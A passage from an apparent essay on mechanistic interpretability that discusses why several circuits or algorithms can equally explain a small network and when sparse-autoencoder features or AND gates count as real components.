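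Using a small network doesn't solve the problem either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple Boolean functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the same network.

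*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not a unique decomposition of the activations, so the evidence does not settle whether they are mechanisms. This is a problem for *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. "Ontic" means roughly that an explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. If an explanation makes correct causal predictions but a rival with different variables predicts the same results, it can remain unclear whether the first is ontic.

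Some explanations of a network are better than others, even when several are accurate. Algorithm B matches the network only because its map changes the meaning of an edit from one text to the next, and such a map gets harder to specify as the number of features grows. A short list of features with fixed directions can be used to predict the effects of untested combinations. If those predictions succeed, the features capture something about how the network is organised, even if other accurate descriptions exist.

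The three readings of the AND layer, however, agree on every row of the damage table. They differ over what to call a part, and further interventions on the same layer would not change that. How the layer fits into a larger network matters more. If the layer is random and no later layer uses its ANDs, the gates exist only in our description. It makes sense to call the gates components, and the features the signals they exchange, when later layers use particular ANDs, noise is removed between layers, and the network's inputs are sparse.

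A claim of this kind should come with limits, because each gate is only approximately separate from the others, and only on some inputs. In the worked example, false alarms are already common with five active features.
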